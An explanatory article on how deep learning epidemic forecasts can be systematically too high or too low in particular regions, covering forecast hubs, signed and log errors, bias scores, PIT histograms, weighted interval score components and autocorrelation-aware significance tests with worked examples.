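# Systematic over- and under-forecasting of disease outcomes across regions by deep learning models

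## What regional disease forecasts are and what it means for one to be biased

A regional disease forecast is a prediction of how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths health authorities will record in a particular place over a coming period, usually the next few weeks. Health agencies collect these forecasts for every state in a country, or every country on a continent, and use them to plan hospital beds, staffing and public warnings. Many of the newer forecasts come from deep learning models, which are neural networks with several layers that learn from past counts how an epidemic tends to progress. A single network often forecasts for all the regions, and it can look accurate overall even if its forecasts are too low in one state for most of a winter and too high in another. Forecasters call this consistent error in one direction bias.

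### The parts of a forecast

A forecast can be checked only if the forecaster has specified its target, region, origin and horizon. The target is the reported quantity, such as weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, and the region is the area it covers. The forecast origin is the date the forecast is made, and the model can use only data available by then. The horizon is the length of time between the origin and the date being forecast. The direction of error may differ between horizons, so a single run of a model may forecast too many admissions for Ohio one week ahead and too few three weeks ahead.

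A prediction is either a single number (a point forecast) or a set of quantiles, which are values with probabilities attached. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives a real example in its guide for teams that submit to FluSight, its influenza forecasting program. One line of a file dated April 6, 2024 contains the location Alaska, the week ending March 30, the quantile level 0.3 and the value 8. This means the forecast probability that Alaska's final count for that week would be eight or fewer was 30%. The file has 5,865 such lines, covering 23 quantile levels for each of five horizons in 51 locations. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is usually also used as the point forecast. Pairs of quantiles on either side of the median form prediction intervals. For example, the values at 0.05 and 0.95 bound a 90% interval.

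The Alaska line is for a week that had already ended. Because hospitals report late, FluSight's horizons start at minus one week, with an estimate of what last week's count will be after the late reports arrive (a "nowcast").

Forecast intervals can be very wide. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), with data as of November 11, gave an interval of 8,300 to 34,400 national admissions for the week ending November 28. When intervals are this wide, forecasts can run too high or too low for a long time while each week's outcome still falls inside the interval.

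### How deep learning models turn past counts into a forecast

The task has the same form for every kind of network. *DeepCOVID* (Rodríguez, Tabassum and colleagues, 2021) defines it for one region as predicting the next k values of the target from its values up to the present, y₁ to y_N, and other signals for the same dates, such as mobility or testing. The paper uses k = 4 for weekly deaths and k = 28 for daily hospital admissions. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs for past dates score well against what followed. For quantile forecasts, the usual penalty is the pinball loss, which weights over-forecasts and under-forecasts differently.

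Recurrent networks process the series one time step at a time. At each step the network combines the new count with an internal state, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier steps. After the last step, an output layer converts the state into forecasts. The best-known version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has gates, which are small learned functions that set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to add. Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, built an LSTM to forecast daily hospital admissions in US states up to 28 days ahead, with parallel streams for short- and long-term patterns. Besides each state's own history, the model uses a measure of admissions in socially connected states, based on Facebook friendship counts.

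Graph neural networks model the links between regions. Each region is a node, and weighted edges between nodes represent adjacency, travel or similarity. The network first condenses each region's recent counts into a list of numbers, often with a recurrent component. It then updates each list with a weighted mix of the neighbors' lists, a step called message passing, and an output layer turns the result into forecasts. A rise in one state can therefore lift the forecast for a neighboring state before that state's own counts rise, but a reporting error can spread the same way. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes ColaGNN, an early example for epidemics. ColaGNN uses a recurrent network with attention, a learned weighting of inputs, to capture how the locations' epidemics evolve together, and adds a convolution layer before the message passing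 to capture longer patterns in time.

A transformer processes the whole history at once. A common design cuts the series into short patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and applies attention across all of them, so a pattern from ten weeks ago can affect the forecast as much as last week's count. *EPI-SST* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an encoder of this kind. The model takes twelve past values and produces a mean and a variance for each of the next eight steps. It places a renewal equation between the encoder and the forecast, which ties each step of the forecast to the one before. In this equation, new infections equal a weighted sum of recent infections times a reproduction number.

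Pretrained time-series models, or foundation models, are often transformers too, but their developers train them on a large, mixed collection of series before anyone applies them to a particular epidemic. The user then supplies a region's history and gets a forecast without re-estimating any parameters, which *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls zero-shot forecasting. In *Chronos-2*, for example, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-million-parameter model on real and synthetic series. The model rescales each series by its own past, cuts it into patches, and alternates between attention over time within a series and attention across the series in a group. A final layer outputs quantiles for all future steps together. If the user puts several countries in one group, the model can infer relations between them from the recent data alone.

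Short records make it hard to train any network that must learn from data on the disease itself. The DeepCOVID team had about one month of meaningful data when it began forecasting in April 2020. It judged this too little for a recurrent network and chose a small feedforward one, with hidden layers of 10, 5 and 2 units. A common remedy is the pooled model, one network trained on data from many regions, so that fifty short series can substitute for one long one. The drawback is that a single set of parameters has to fit regions whose epidemics, hospitals and reporting practices differ.

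### Forecast hubs

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams for the same targets, in one format and on one schedule, and compares them with one agreed set of observations. Without a hub or something similar, it is very hard to tell whether a model does worse in one place than in another. According to hubdocs, the documentation for widely used hub software, most infectious disease forecasts of the early 2010s came out months or years after the event. Teams also forecast different targets, such as weekly incidence or the date of the peak, and scored themselves with different measures.

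The largest record of forecasts so far comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022) count more than 92 million predictions from 110 models between the hub's launch in April 2020 and May 2022. The hub time-stamped every forecast, so anyone can verify that it was public before the outcome. It also ran a persistence baseline, whose point forecast repeats the last observed value, and published an ensemble that combined the teams' submissions. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes a European counterpart that covered 32 countries. FluSight does the same for influenza, and in the week of November 11, 2026 its ensemble combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups.

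Hubs are useful for studying regional bias because a model in a hub forecasts the same outcome for many places on the same day. Researchers can compare its errors in Ohio and Florida, week by week, with those of the baseline. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) used the COVID-19 hub to make this kind of comparison across 52 US jurisdictions, and its model had lower average error than the hub's ensemble in most of them.

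Much less forecast data is available below the state level. The US hub accepted county forecasts only for cases, and these had seven quantiles, compared with up to 23 for forecasts of hospital admissions and deaths. A forecast that is right for a state may be too low for its cities and too high for its rural counties, and these errors can't be detected from a state-level archive of admissions.

### What counts as bias

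Throughout, error means forecast minus observation:

signed error = forecast value − observed value

Error here is the forecast minus the observed value, so a negative error is an under-forecast and a positive error is an over-forecast. Some papers subtract the forecast from the observed value instead, and their figures appear below with the sign reversed.

Forecast bias is a tendency of these signed errors to lean in one direction over many forecasts, so one bad miss is not enough to show it. In a constructed example, one model has errors of −30, +25, −20 and +25 over four weeks, which average to zero. A second model has errors of −6, −5, −7 and −6, which average to −6. The second model is biased even though it is far more accurate.

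Errors can "lean" in one direction by number, when most of them fall on that side, or by size, when their average does. Suppose a forecast is 5 too high in each of nine weeks and 45 too low in the tenth, when a surge arrives. The average error is zero, yet the forecast was too high in nine weeks out of ten. Epidemic counts often surge suddenly, so the two measures can disagree in practice, and a claim of bias should specify which one it uses.

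The usual accuracy measures do not reveal bias because they discard the sign of each error. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that mean absolute error and root mean squared error, the measures most methods papers prefer, do not separate underestimates from overestimates, although the two have different consequences for decisions. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 40 multi-region datasets, and its four measures were still all built from absolute or squared errors. The headline result for Chronos-2 has the same limit. On respiratory illness in 31 European countries, it was competitive with an ensemble of specialist models one week ahead and beat it at longer horizons, by a score that combines misses in both directions. This is good evidence of accuracy, but it does not show whether the remaining error in, say, Portugal was mostly on the low side.

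Overconfidence is different from bias, meaning that a forecast's intervals are too narrow and observations fall outside them more often than the stated probability implies. In the 2023–24 season, the 90% intervals of Influpaint, a generative model that took part in FluSight, contained 71.7% of the observations and its 50% intervals contained only 28.7%, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). The intervals were therefore too narrow, badly placed, or both. If the misses fell equally above and below, the model was overconfident but not biased. A model can also be biased without being overconfident. If its median is always 100 and its interval runs from 20 to 180, a count of 150 every week always falls inside the interval, but the model's median is too low every time.

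Bias is also distinct from unfairness between groups, which is a violation of error parity, the condition that forecast errors are distributed alike across groups of places or people. A model that forecasts 20% too low everywhere is biased, but its percentage error is the same in every region. Another model's errors might average zero in both rich and poor counties but be three times as large in the poor ones. That model violates parity without being biased in either group. A model has both faults when its under-forecasts are concentrated in particular communities, and this is the case that worries people most.

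All of these definitions compare the forecast with the reported count. If a region's surveillance system records only half of its infections, a forecast that matches the reported count has zero error. A forecast can therefore have zero bias and still misstate the size of the epidemic.

### How regional errors cancel in a national average

Suppose a model forecasts 100 admissions in each of two regions, and the regions then record 180 and 40. The numbers are constructed.

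| | Forecast | Recorded | Signed error | Error as share of recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region A | 100 | 180 | −80 | −44% |
| Region B | 100 | 40 | +60 | +150% |
| Both together | 200 | 220 | −20 | −9% |

Neither region received a usable forecast, even though the mean signed error per region is only −10 and the combined forecast is 9% too low, an error most planners would accept. The mean absolute error, 70, reflects the size of the errors but doesn't show that A's forecast was too low and B's too high. If the same pattern repeats for ten weeks, the national average error stays at −10, because more data reduces only random noise and these errors are systematic.

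The sign of the average error also depends on whether errors are measured in admissions or percentages. The average is −10 admissions, an under-forecast. The average of the two percentage errors is +53%, an over-forecast, because a miss of 60 is large relative to the 40 admissions in region B. Both averages are correct, but neither describes the error in region A or region B.

Errors can also cancel within a single region. If a forecast is 50 admissions too low in each week of a wave's rise and 50 too high in each week of an equally long decline, its average error over the season is zero.

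## Measuring the direction of forecast errors

A measure of forecast bias has to keep the sign of each error. The choice of measure then depends on what the forecaster has published. A point forecast is enough to calculate a signed error, while a set of quantiles also shows where each observation fell in the forecast distribution. Which region has the worst forecasts, and sometimes the direction of the bias, can depend on the measure used.

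### Four scales for a point forecast

The simplest measure is the mean signed error. For n forecasts f₁ to fₙ of one region at one horizon, and the observations y₁ to yₙ that followed,

mean signed error = (1/n) Σ (fₜ − yₜ)

The mean error is in the units of the target, and multiplying it by the number of forecasts, n, gives the net shortfall or excess. A mean error of −30 admissions per week over a 20-week season means the forecasts fell short by a net 600 admissions.

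Evaluators also use three scales that adjust for the size of the region or of its epidemic. Error per head is the signed error divided by the population, usually in units of 100,000 people. Relative error is the signed error divided by the observed count. Log error is ln f − ln y, or ln(f/y), where f is the forecast and y is the observed count. It is −0.69 when the forecast is half the observed count and +0.69 when it is double. The table applies all four scales to made-up numbers.

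| Region | Population | Forecast | Recorded | Signed error | Per 100,000 | Relative error | Log error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 20 million | 1,700 | 2,000 | −300 | −1.5 | −15% | −0.16 |
| X | 1 million | 100 | 150 | −50 | −5.0 | −33% | −0.41 |
| Y | 1 million | 20 | 10 | +10 | +1.0 | +100% | +0.69 |
| Z | 1 million | 4 | 10 | −6 | −0.6 | −60% | −0.92 |

Each region has the largest error on one of the scales. W has the largest error in number of admissions, and X has the largest per head. Y and Z both recorded ten admissions. Y has the larger relative error, because its forecast was 100% too high and Z's was 60% too low. But Z has the larger error on the log scale, because its forecast was off by a factor of 2.5 and Y's by a factor of 2.

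Relative error is asymmetric because a forecast of a count can't be more than 100% too low but can be 1,000% too high. This distorts averages. Suppose a region alternates unpredictably between 50 and 150 admissions and the forecast is always 100. The mean signed error is zero, but the relative errors are +100% and −33%, which average to +33%. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which drops the signs, favors low forecasts. A team would get its best MAPE in this region by always forecasting 50. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) advises caution with MAPE because it does not reward forecasters for reporting either the median or the mean of their predictive distribution.

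The log scale suits epidemics better because they grow and shrink by multiplication. If the last count was c, the forecast for h weeks ahead is f, and the actual count is y, then the forecast weekly growth rate is ln(f/c)/h and the actual rate is ln(y/c)/h. Subtracting the actual rate from the forecast rate leaves ln(f/y)/h. The log error is therefore h times the error in the growth rate, so an evaluator can compare errors in Wyoming with errors in California. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, proposed scoring forecasts after a transformation of this kind. Bosse (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, adds a statistical reason: if the standard deviation of counts is roughly proportional to their mean, taking logs gives large and small counts about the same spread. On data from the European COVID-19 hub, the log scale changed the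 ranking of forecasters and made scores more even across time and space.

On the log scale, a region with a handful of cases can look badly biased because of errors too small to matter to a hospital. Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators add a constant, often 1, to both the forecast and the observation. With a constant of 1, a forecast of 0 admissions when 1 occurs has the same log error as a forecast of 99 when 199 occur.

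In the earlier example of two regions, the forecast was 100 admissions for each, and the actual counts were 180 and 40. The log errors are −0.59 and +0.92. Their mean is +0.16, meaning forecasts were typically 18% too high. The mean error in admissions is −10 and the mean relative error is +53%, so the sign of the mean error depends on the scale.

### How much large counts should weigh

Averages of raw errors give most of the weight to populous regions and to the peaks of waves. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting, arguing that a score should penalize forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. A relative measure treats the two errors alike. Halliday, Stoner and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives*, also defend it in a study of Brazil's 27 federative units. They acknowledge that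 high counts dominate their scores, but argue that a casualty does not matter less because it happens in a more populous region.

The objection is that small regions then have almost no effect on the score. In the table above, W accounts for 82% of the total absolute error and Z for less than 2%. If the forecast for Z had been zero, the total would have risen only from 366 to 370.

Using Brazilian data, Halliday and colleagues estimated how many cases had occurred in the current week, before hospitals had reported them all, and compared their model with NobBS, a widely cited method for the same task. Over all units, their model's mean absolute error for severe respiratory illness was between 57 and 59 cases, depending on assumptions about reporting delays, compared with about 81 for NobBS. When they plotted the ratio of the two models' errors for each unit, the improvement tended to be larger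 where counts were higher, so the improvement in a unit with few cases is probably smaller than the overall figure suggests.

The casualty argument for counting each missed admission once works well for a national total. But a sum over regions can't show which regions are over- or under-forecast, on any scale. Detecting regional bias requires a signed error for each region, preferably both in admissions and on the log scale. A large log error with a tiny error in admissions usually points to a small region or a quiet season, while a small log error with a large error in admissions points to a modest percentage miss in a very large region.

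### The bias score

A forecast distribution allows a measure that does not depend on the region's size. Let F(y) be the forecast probability of a value at or below the observation y. The bias score is

B = 1 − 2F(y)

If the observation equals the forecast median, F(y) is 0.5 and B is 0. If the observation is above the entire forecast distribution, the forecast was too low and B is −1, its lowest possible value. If the observation is below the entire distribution, B is +1.

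Hub forecasts consist of quantiles, so an evaluator knows F(y) only approximately. Lison, McLeod and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater*, use a version for this format. With q(τ) as the forecast quantile at level τ,

B = 1 − 2 × (the highest τ for which q(τ) ≤ y), if y is at or below the median

B = 1 − 2 × (the lowest τ for which q(τ) ≥ y), if y is at or above the median

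By convention, an observation beyond the outermost quantile scores −1 or +1.

Suppose a hypothetical forecast has quantiles of 50, 80, 100, 120 and 160 admissions at the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. If 130 admissions follow, the lowest quantile at or above 130 is 160, at level 0.95, so B is −0.9. Interpolating between 120 and 160 would put the observation at level 0.8 and make B −0.6. The quantile version rounds away from the median, and more coarsely when there are fewer quantiles. Scores for county forecasts with 7 quantiles are therefore not strictly comparable with scores for state forecasts with 23.

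Lison and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of virus concentrations in Swiss wastewater up to 14 days ahead, made with a Bayesian model rather than a neural network. The average score stayed above −0.25 while infections were rising and below 0.17 while they were falling. A score of −0.25 puts the observation, on average, at the 62.5% quantile of the forecast, since (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and a score of 0.17 corresponds to the 41.5% quantile. Lison and colleagues regard this as little bias. Opposite biases in the two phases would have partly canceled in a single average.

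Because the score has no units, it also works well on a map or grid of regions. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a software package for scoring forecasts, shows a heat map of bias by location, with red for over-forecasts and blue for under-forecasts.

The bias score does not measure how far off a forecast was. In the example, 161 admissions and 1,000 admissions both give −1. The score also depends on the width of the forecast distribution. If the observation exceeds the median by 20 every week, a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 20 gives a B of −0.68. A standard deviation of 80 gives −0.20, although the median is just as far off. A team can therefore bring its bias score closer to zero by widening its intervals, so reports should give a signed error alongside it.

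### One-sided coverage

One-sided coverage is the share of weeks in which the observation falls at or below a given forecast quantile, calculated separately for each quantile. It should be 25% for the 0.25 quantile, 75% for the 0.75 quantile, and so on. The next table gives hypothetical results for two models.

| Quantile level | Share at or below, model that forecasts too low | Share at or below, overconfident model |
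| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 90% |

The model that forecasts too low and the overconfident model have the same interval coverage. For both, the 90% interval contains 80% of the observations and the 50% interval contains 40%. One-sided coverage, the share of observations at or below each predicted quantile, distinguishes them. For the model that forecasts too low, this share is below the stated level at every quantile. For the overconfident model, it is too high at the low quantiles, too low at the high quantiles and correct at the median.

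Small counts need more care because observations often equal a quantile exactly. Suppose a small state records no deaths in 60% of weeks, one in 30% and two in 10%, and a model forecasts exactly these probabilities. Its 0.25 quantile is 0, and 60% of observations are at or below 0. The quantile looks far too high because 60% is well above 25%, even though the forecast is perfect. An evaluator who used only this share could therefore find over-forecasting in every thinly populated region of a country. Wolffram (2025), in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, uses coverage plots that show two shares for each quantile level. The lower share counts observations strictly below the quantile, and the upper share also includes those equal to it. If the level lies between the two shares, as 25% lies between 0% and 60%, there is no sign of bias at that quantile. Wolffram draws these plots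 for US COVID-19 forecasts at the national level and for Vermont.

### Histograms of the probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) is F(y), the same quantity used in the bias score. If a model's stated probabilities are right, its PIT values over many weeks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of the observations in each tenth of the forecast distribution. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* associates a U-shaped histogram of PIT values with overconfidence, a hump in the middle with intervals that are too wide, and a triangle with bias.

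A PIT value near 0 means that the observation fell in the lower tail of the forecast distribution, so the forecast was too high. Bars piled up on the left of a PIT histogram therefore indicate over-forecasting, and bars piled up on the right indicate under-forecasting. Bracher and colleagues interpret the shapes the opposite way, taking an L shape as downward bias of forecasts and a J shape as upward bias, but this conflicts with their own formula, which defines the PIT as F(y).

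Bracher and colleagues' example uses two models from the 2016–17 FluSight season, KCDE (based on kernel density estimation) and SARIMA (a seasonal autoregressive model). Neither model's histogram showed apparent bias, but both models' prediction intervals were too wide. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of the observations, and KCDE's contained all of them. Bracher and colleagues also explain how to draw the histogram from quantiles, by counting how many observations fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. An observation that equals the quantile between two bins counts as half in each.

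Pooling PIT values across regions can produce a misleading U-shaped histogram. If a model forecasts too low in half the states and too high in the other half, the values pile up near 1 in the first group and near 0 in the second. The pooled histogram then looks like that of an overconfident model. Widening all the prediction intervals in response would leave both biases in place. Separate histograms for each region avoid this problem, but a 30-week season provides an average of only three observations per bin in a ten-bin histogram, so chance alone will make the bars uneven.

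### The weighted interval score and its three parts

Forecast hubs commonly compare models by the weighted interval score (WIS), which measures the distance between a quantile forecast and the observation. Its building block is the score of a single interval. Let l and u be the ends of a central interval with a stated probability of 1 − α, and let (x)₊ stand for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The interval score is

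IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)₊ + (2/α)(y − u)₊

A wide interval costs more than a narrow one, and an observation outside the interval adds a penalty in proportion to its distance. The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½)

The US COVID-19 hub used K = 11, with intervals from 10% to 98%. If the forecast is only a median, K is 0 and the WIS is the absolute error.

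Multiplying out the formula separates it into three parts. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in both penalties, so each miss enters at its plain distance from the interval, while the width keeps the weight αₖ/2. The median term also divides in two, because |y − m| equals (m − y)₊ + (y − m)₊. Collecting the terms gives

dispersion = Σₖ (αₖ/2)(uₖ − lₖ) / (K + ½)

overprediction = [½ (m − y)₊ + Σₖ (lₖ − y)₊] / (K + ½)

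underprediction = [½ (y − m)₊ + Σₖ (y − uₖ)₊] / (K + ½)

These add up exactly to the WIS. For any one observation, at least one of the two penalties is zero.

Suppose the two regions that recorded 180 and 40 admissions both had the constructed forecast used above, with a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 50 to 160. K is 2, so the divisor is 2.5. Dispersion does not depend on the observation, so it is (0.25 × 40 + 0.05 × 110) / 2.5 = 6.2 in both regions.

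| | Region A, observed 180 | Region B, observed 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the distance from the median | 40 | 30 |
| Distance outside the 50% interval | 60 | 40 |
| Distance outside the 90% interval | 20 | 10 |
| Sum divided by 2.5 | 48 (underprediction) | 32 (overprediction) |
| Dispersion | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| WIS | 54.2 | 38.2 |

The average WIS is 46.2, made up of 6.2 for dispersion, 24 for underprediction and 16 for overprediction. This average includes both errors, which largely canceled in the mean signed error. An evaluator still needs a breakdown by region to see that A's forecast was the low one. If the evaluator takes logs of the quantiles and observations before scoring, region A scores 0.39 and region B 0.61, so B now has the worse forecast.

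The WIS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles. Training a network on the pinball loss at the hub's quantile levels is therefore equivalent to training it on the WIS, if both are computed on the same scale.

An observation below the prediction interval counts as overprediction, because the term describes the forecast, which was too high. Some papers swap the labels. In its formula, *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) labels the penalty for an observation below the interval "under prediction" and the penalty for one above it "over prediction". This does not affect the paper's model comparisons, which use total WIS, but anyone who used components with these labels to measure regional bias would get its direction backwards. A single week in which every forecast quantile was above the observation is enough to check how software labels the components, because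 the whole penalty should appear as overprediction.

### Why total scores cannot show direction

The root mean squared error (RMSE) discards the sign of each error. Its square equals the square of the mean signed error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors, and the RMSE alone does not show how large each part is. It gives only an upper limit on the size of the bias.

Total WIS has the same weakness. With the forecast in the worked example, an observation of 24 gives a WIS of 54.2, the same as an observation of 180, but the 48 points of penalty are for overprediction rather than underprediction. Two models with equal scores may therefore need opposite corrections. The split also helps explain why scores differ. In the FluSight comparison by Bracher and colleagues, KCDE had a mean WIS of 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, so SARIMA's higher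 score came from larger penalties for misses.

A skewed outcome can produce unequal penalties for overprediction and underprediction even when the forecast is unbiased. Suppose weekly admissions are equally likely to be 80, 90, 110 or 200. A forecaster who knows this gives a median of 100 and a 50% interval of 85 to 155. A quarter of the outcomes fall below 85, half below 100 and three quarters below 155, so the stated probabilities are right, and the mean bias score is zero. Yet the average penalty is 16.7 for underprediction and 3.3 for overprediction, because 200 is so far above the forecast.

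In this example, forecasting the median gives a mean signed error of −20. Forecasting the mean, 120, would bring that error to zero but would be too high in three weeks out of four. No single number is unbiased in both senses when the outcome is skewed like this.

Epidemic counts are often skewed, with many moderate weeks and a few very high ones, so even a good model normally has a somewhat larger penalty for underprediction than for overprediction. Real bias is more likely if the median forecast is also below the observed count in far more than half the weeks, or if other models had a much smaller gap between the two penalties for the same region and dates. Taking logs before scoring often removes much of the skew and makes the penalties easier to compare.

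### Splitting the difference between distributions into shift and dispersion

The WIS compares a forecast distribution with a single observed number. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar decomposition of the difference between two distributions, F and G. These could be two models' forecasts for the same week, or a model's predictions and the observed frequencies over many years.

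The simplest distance they use is the average gap between the quantiles of F and G over all probability levels. To split it, they compare the central intervals of F and G at every coverage level from 0 to 100%. If both ends of F's interval are higher than the matching ends of G's, twice the smaller gap counts as an upward shift, and if both are lower, it counts as a downward shift. The difference in length counts as more dispersion if F's interval is longer and less dispersion if it is shorter. Averaging each of these four components over the coverage levels and halving the results gives values that add up exactly to the distance.

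Suppose, hypothetically, that F's 50% interval is 80 to 120 and G's is 100 to 160. F's lower end is 20 below G's and its upper end is 40 below, for a total gap of 60. Twice the smaller gap, or 40, counts as downward shift. The remaining 20 counts as lower dispersion, since F's interval is 40 long and G's is 60. If G's interval were 70 to 160, it would contain F's, and the whole gap of 50 would count as dispersion, even though F's midpoint is 100 and G's is 115. The shift component can therefore miss some of the directional difference between two forecasts at a given interval level.

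Resin and colleagues tried the method on climate models and economic surveys, not on disease. For temperature extremes, it showed upward bias in some climate models, downward bias in others and too much dispersion in most. In epidemic forecasting, the method could be used to compare several models' forecasts for one region. This could show, before any counts are available, that one network consistently forecasts lower values than the rest. The counts would still be needed to tell whether that network or the others are wrong.

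Comparing forecasts with observed frequencies is harder for epidemics because each region has only one count per week, and combining a season's counts into one distribution mixes the peak with the quiet weeks. A model that forecast the wave a month late could match that distribution almost perfectly, even though its forecasts were too low while admissions rose and too high while they fell.

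## Telling systematic regional bias from chance

If a model's forecasts for Ohio were too low on average last winter, the model may have a persistent fault, or it may have missed one surge that nobody could have foreseen. A statistical test can help distinguish these explanations, but the simplest tests treat each week's error as independent evidence. Weekly forecast errors are usually far from independent, so these tests will indicate bias in many places where there is none.

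### How little a year of errors can show

Errors in successive forecasts are correlated partly because the forecasts overlap. Four-week-ahead forecasts made on January 1 and January 8 have three weeks in common, so an unforeseen surge in those weeks makes both too low. If each error is the sum of four equally large and independent weekly surprises, the correlation is 0.75 between errors one week apart, 0.5 at two weeks, 0.25 at three and zero at four. Even an ideal forecaster's errors would be correlated like this, and 52 weekly errors would provide about as much information about the mean as 13 independent ones. Using several horizons doesn't help much, because forecasts made one, two and three weeks before the same date often miss the same event.

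Although an ideal forecaster's one-week-ahead errors would be uncorrelated from week to week, real models' errors are often correlated. Epidemics rise and fall over many weeks, so a model that responds slowly to a wave forecasts too low throughout the rise.

Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, give a formula for the number of independent observations that would be as informative about the mean as n correlated ones. They wrote it for climate data, but it applies to any series in which the correlation shrinks by the same factor r with each step:

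effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

In a constructed example, 52 weekly forecast errors have a mean of −12 admissions, a standard deviation of 40 and a correlation of 0.8 between successive weeks. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 40/√52 = 5.55 and the t-statistic would be −12/5.55 = −2.16, which is significant at the 5% level. But the correlation reduces the effective sample size to 52 × (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or about 5.8. The standard error is then 16.6 and the t-statistic is −0.72, which is consistent with chance.

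This result does not show that the model is unbiased. With a standard error of 16.6, only an average error of more than about 33 admissions would have been statistically significant, so the test would probably miss a true bias of −12. Detecting it would take over seven years of similar data. The corrected test is also unreliable here. In simulations, Zwiers and von Storch found that it gives too many false positives when r has to be estimated from the data, unless the effective sample size is larger than about 30. With a correlation of 0.8, reaching that size takes 270 weeks of data.

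Neighboring states go through the same wave, so their errors are correlated and adding regions helps less than adding independent observations would. If the errors of 50 states have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, their average is about as informative as the average from two independent states. Given the correlation over time as well, the 2,600 errors from 50 states and 52 weeks provide about as much information about the overall bias as 11 independent errors.

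### A test of zero mean error

A more general test estimates the correlations at several lags instead of assuming one pattern. For one region and one horizon, it has four steps:

1. List the n signed errors in date order and calculate their mean.
2. For each lag h, calculate the autocovariance γ(h), which is the average product of deviations from the mean h weeks apart. γ(0) is the ordinary variance.
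3. Combine them into a long-run variance, v = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − h/M) γ(h), summing over lags from 1 to M − 1. M is a cutoff, often about √n.
4. Calculate the interval: mean error ± c √(v/n). With a long record, c is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, the test finds bias.

In *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts*, Brigatto, Street and colleagues (2024) used this kind of interval on 14 years of forecasts of the water flowing into Brazil's hydroelectric reservoirs, a longer record than most epidemic forecasters have. In the Southeast, the official model's forecasts were too high by an average of 1.28 gigawatts one month ahead and 6.73 gigawatts 24 months ahead. Both biases were statistically significant.

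With shorter records, the estimate of v is itself uncertain, and c should be larger. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, use a correction that depends on b = M/n:

c = 1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

For 52 weeks and a cutoff of 7, c is 2.37. If the autocorrelations in the constructed case fall off as 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, the standard error is about 12 and the interval runs from about −40 to +16. The t-statistic is −1.0 rather than −0.72 because the cutoff and the declining weights leave out roughly half of the long-run variance, so a robust test can still understate the uncertainty.

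Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, measured how badly this can go wrong. They simulated 10,000 records of 50 observations for each setting and tested at the 5% level whether two forecasts were equally accurate, which also comes down to testing a mean. One of the forecasts ignored a persistent driver of the outcome. These are their results with a cutoff of about √n and the larger critical values:

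| Persistence of the driver | Difference found when there was none | Difference found when there was one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 22.9% | 15.7% |

At a persistence of 0.8, the test found a difference less often when one existed than when none did. None of the cutoffs in the study fixed this. An evaluator with only one season of strongly correlated errors needs additional seasons of data more than a better formula.

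### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

A mean error of zero can hide a bias that depends on the level of the forecast. The usual check, which economists call a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, fits the line

observed value = a + b × forecast

and tests whether a = 0 and b = 1 together. The standard errors need the same allowance for autocorrelation. In a made-up example with a = 40, b = 0.6 and an average forecast of 100, the mean error is zero. But when the model forecasts 200 admissions, an average of 160 follow, and when it forecasts 50, an average of 70 follow. Its high forecasts are too high and its low ones too low.

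*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) shows a similar contrast in practice at one of the longer horizons. The fitted line crossed the line of perfect forecasts close to the average forecast, which suggests little overall bias, but its slope differed from 1. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) extends the regression to individual quantiles, which could show a hospital planner that a model's 0.95 quantile is too low before large waves even though its median is fine.

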